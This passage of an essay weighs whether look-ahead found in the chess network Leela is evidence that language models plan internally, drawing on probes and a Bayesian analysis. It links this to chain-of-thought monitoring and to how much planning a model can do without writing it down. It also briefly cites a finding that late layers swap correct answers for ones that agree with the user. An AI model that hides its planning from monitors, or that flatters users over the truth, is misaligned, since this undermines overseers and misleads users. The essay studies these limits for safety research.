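The difference matters for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Monitoring works best if a model can't do much planning without writing it down. Xu and colleagues think their results give monitoring some support, if similar limits hold beyond their puzzle. The chess experiments point the other way, because Leela uses information about moves two and four turns ahead without writing anything. This lookahead is short, though, and fades by about the seventh move. The language models in the graph experiments reached a similar number of steps, but the two limits can't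 be compared directly, because a step along a chain with no branches is much simpler than a chess move that the opponent can answer in several ways.

### One game or many tasks

Leela can devote all its parameters to chess, which has fixed rules and a clear goal, and where looking ahead often helps. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that chess may be unusual in this respect. A language model has to divide its capacity among grammar, facts, styles and many kinds of problem, and planning doesn't help with most of these.

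*Risks from Learned Optimization*, however, gives a reason to think language models might learn search. In its toy formula, the advantage of search grows with the number of different situations a model faces, and a language model faces far more kinds of situation than Leela does. If one general search procedure could handle them all, pretraining might produce it.

The evidence so far fits this prediction poorly. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen3 models used different internal mechanisms for choosing "an" before "accountant" and for completing a rhyme. They expect models to develop planning abilities task by task, starting with tasks that are common and matter most to the training loss. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, although a general procedure exists. A language model might therefore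 look ahead in one kind of task and rely on patterns in another, as Leela's attention head L12H12 matters for sacrifices but not for every tactic.

Because a language model handles many kinds of tasks, finding look-ahead in Leela is weak evidence about which of them would bring it out in a language model. We also can't conclude much about the other tasks if we fail to find look-ahead in a language model on one.

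### Size, attention and the form of the input

Qwen3-32B has about 300 times as many parameters as Leela, which has about 70 times as many as the toy network. The graph experiments suggest that size alone does little for search, so the extra capacity of language models is a weak reason to expect Leela's results to carry over to them. The longest chain that a trained model could trace rose from three steps for a model with 1.6 million parameters to five for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Larger models improved more at handling many branches than at tracing long ones.

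The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, but it reached seven steps using examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. The test is lenient, because a model passes at a given length if it does detectably better than chance with at least one number of branches, even by a small margin.

Size also seems to affect how far a model can apply a method it has already found. Large models trained on chains of five steps could solve some problems of up to eight steps. But models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. The models could therefore carry out longer chains than they could discover by training on the answers.

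The number of layers may be less of a constraint than the tree-climbing network made it seem. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer whose look-ahead horizon is

1 + 2^(k − 3)

steps with k layers. For eight layers, the formula gives 33 steps, while the eight-layer transformer that Xu and colleagues trained learned three. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it suggests that the obstacle lies in training. The mathematical result also depends on carefully prepared data in which the search steps are written out. Ordinary text contains few examples like that.

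In a language model, unlike in Leela, a token can use information only from earlier tokens. When a question follows a long description, the model has to process the description before it knows the question. Brinkmann's tree network had the same restriction, and it used earlier token positions to climb from nodes that might be useful. The restriction probably makes internal planning harder for a language model, which weakens the inference from chess a little. But it doesn't make planning impossible, because the toy networks plan under it, and DeepMind's chess network plays well under it.

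Because Leela's input is a board, researchers could also guess where to look for future moves. A sentence has no fixed place for a word the model has not written yet, so a failure to find look-ahead in a language model may mean that researchers looked in the wrong place.

Leela-like networks resemble language models more than toy networks do in how seldom they repeat their training data. Many toy experiments on grokking, the late switch to a general rule, repeat a small dataset many times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, warns that nobody has shown that their quantitative findings carry over to large-scale pretraining, where dataset size, the penalty on large parameters and the number of repetitions all differ. DeepMind's chess network saw each of its 15.3 billion examples fewer than three times on average, which is closer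 to how a language model is pretrained.

### Updating the odds

These differences affect one quantity in particular. Let H be the claim that pretrained language models look ahead within a single forward pass on tasks that reward it, and let E be the discovery of look-ahead in Leela. Bayes' rule gives

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of H after learning about Leela. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio. The ratio is large when the chess result is much more likely if language models look ahead than if they don't. When the result is about equally likely either way, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

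The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone who knows the toy results gives H a probability of 25%, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. If language models look ahead, it seems very likely, say 90%, that a strong chess network does too. If they don't, the chess network might still look ahead, say with 60% probability, because its training targets come from a search. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so finding look-ahead in the chess network raises the odds from 1/3 to 1/2 and the probability of H from 25% to 33%.

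If researchers had looked just as carefully and found no look-ahead in Leela, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The odds would have fallen to 1/12, and the probability to about 8%. This negative result would have changed the person's estimate much more than the positive one did, because conditions in Leela so strongly favored look-ahead.

Most of the disagreement over chess as evidence concerns the 60%. A reader who thinks training targets made by search almost guarantee look-ahead might put it at 90%, in which case the Leela result doesn't change the probability of H. A reader who thinks a network would usually rely on patterns, even with such targets, might put it at 30%. The ratio is then 3, and the probability of H rises from 25% to 50%.

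Now suppose that researchers find look-ahead in a second network that also learned from a search, such as DeepMind's. It is tempting to multiply by 1.5 again, but this would count much of the same evidence twice. The correct calculation for two results, E₁ and E₂, is

P(E₁, E₂ | H) / P(E₁, E₂ | not H) = [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, not H)].

The last factor is how surprising the second result is once the first is known. If Leela looks ahead and language models don't, the most likely reason is that training on a search's output produces look-ahead. That reason also applies to the second network, so in the table the chance of its result under "not H" rises from 60% to 90%, and the result adds very little evidence for H.

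| Invented case | Chance if H is true | Chance if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead in Leela | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 25% → 33% |
| Second search-trained network, wrongly treated as independent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 33% → 43% |
| Second search-trained network, given the Leela result | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 33% → 35% |
| Chess model trained on human games, given the Leela result | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 33% → 56% |

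The last row shows why a positive result in a model like Karvonen's would be stronger evidence. Its training targets are the moves that people played, mistakes included, so fewer explanations of look-ahead would apply only to chess engines. The chance under H is only 50% because such a model is fairly weak and might not look ahead even if large language models do. For the same reason, a negative result would be weaker evidence than it would be for Leela. Human players also calculate before they move, so their games contain some results of search, though in a more diluted form that is closer to ordinary text.

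Most of the evidence for look-ahead in chess comes from a single network, T82. Later studies of T82 by Cruz and by Sandmann and colleagues make E more certain, but they do not add two independent cases. Lin and colleagues traced features in BT4, another network from the same project with the same kind of training targets.

The Sokoban agents are more independent in this respect because they learned from rewards without copying a search program, yet they still formed plans that affect their moves. They also differ from language models in ways that Leela doesn't, since they apply the same layers repeatedly and play only one small puzzle. Even so, their result can add more than another one from a chess engine's network because it likely has a different cause.

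### Positions on transfer

Jenner and colleagues draw the most cautious conclusion, writing that their results "certainly don't allow immediate conclusions about LLMs". They do count the results as evidence that complex algorithms can arise in networks that nobody trained to demonstrate them, and they want researchers to check whether language models use similar mechanisms when a task calls for them. This fits a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1.

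Jenner told Filan that the findings in Leela are "unusually clean" because chess is such a simple domain, and that planning inside a language model might look quite different. He thought a similar study of a language model would be much harder but more relevant to people worried about AI. He was also less confident that chess models trained on move sequences plan at all, since they have a harder task and play worse.

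The commenter on Jenner's post disagreed about Leela, concluding that calculation explains little of its skill. He had taken up the question because he thought the answer would decide whether language models can reach human abilities without new algorithmic ideas. But he too was cautious, and did not extend his conclusion to language models, because they can use many passes on one problem. That is a good reason for caution about what a language model can achieve overall, but a weaker one about what happens inside a single pass, where the comparison with Leela is more direct.

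Ruoss and colleagues make the broadest claim, that large transformers can approximate algorithms in general. If they are right, look-ahead in Leela might come mainly from enough parameters and data, and language models have more of both. The likelihood ratio would then be high. But their evidence can't establish this, because all their networks learned from Stockfish and no experiment compares training targets produced by search with other kinds.

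Sandmann and colleagues think overrides like Leela's are likely in any model trained on a broad range of data. The objection about training targets is weaker here, because Leela's targets would have favoured the right move in the forgotten puzzles and the network still overrode that move. A language model's targets are less exact, so it seems at least as likely to do the same.

Sandmann and colleagues cite two related findings from language models. In one, a model's middle layers favoured the correct answer until later layers followed false examples in the prompt. In the other, late layers replaced a correct answer with one that agreed with the user. These results make the general pattern of later layers overriding correct answers more plausible, but neither shows that the correct answer came from look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues say it remains an open question whether algorithmic solutions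 are also overridden in areas such as mathematical reasoning.

Direct tests of language models avoid some of these problems, and the newest give mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had open models of up to 70 billion parameters complete rhyming couplets. Probes at the end of the first line could predict the second line's rhyme, and did so better in larger models. But replacing the activations there with those from a couplet with another rhyme made only one model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, switch to the new rhyme. It did so in up to 63% of attempts, a figure based on only five pairs of prompts. The other models apparently looked back at the first line's last word when they needed it. Hanna and Ameisen could also change the rhyme in the larger Qwen3 models they studied, but the words leading up to it were no better suited to the new ending. In simpler cases such as "an accountant",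 models with at least 14 billion parameters reliably chose the article that fitted the next word. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that a model's activations reveal little about later steps in its written reasoning, except in tasks with a regular pattern.
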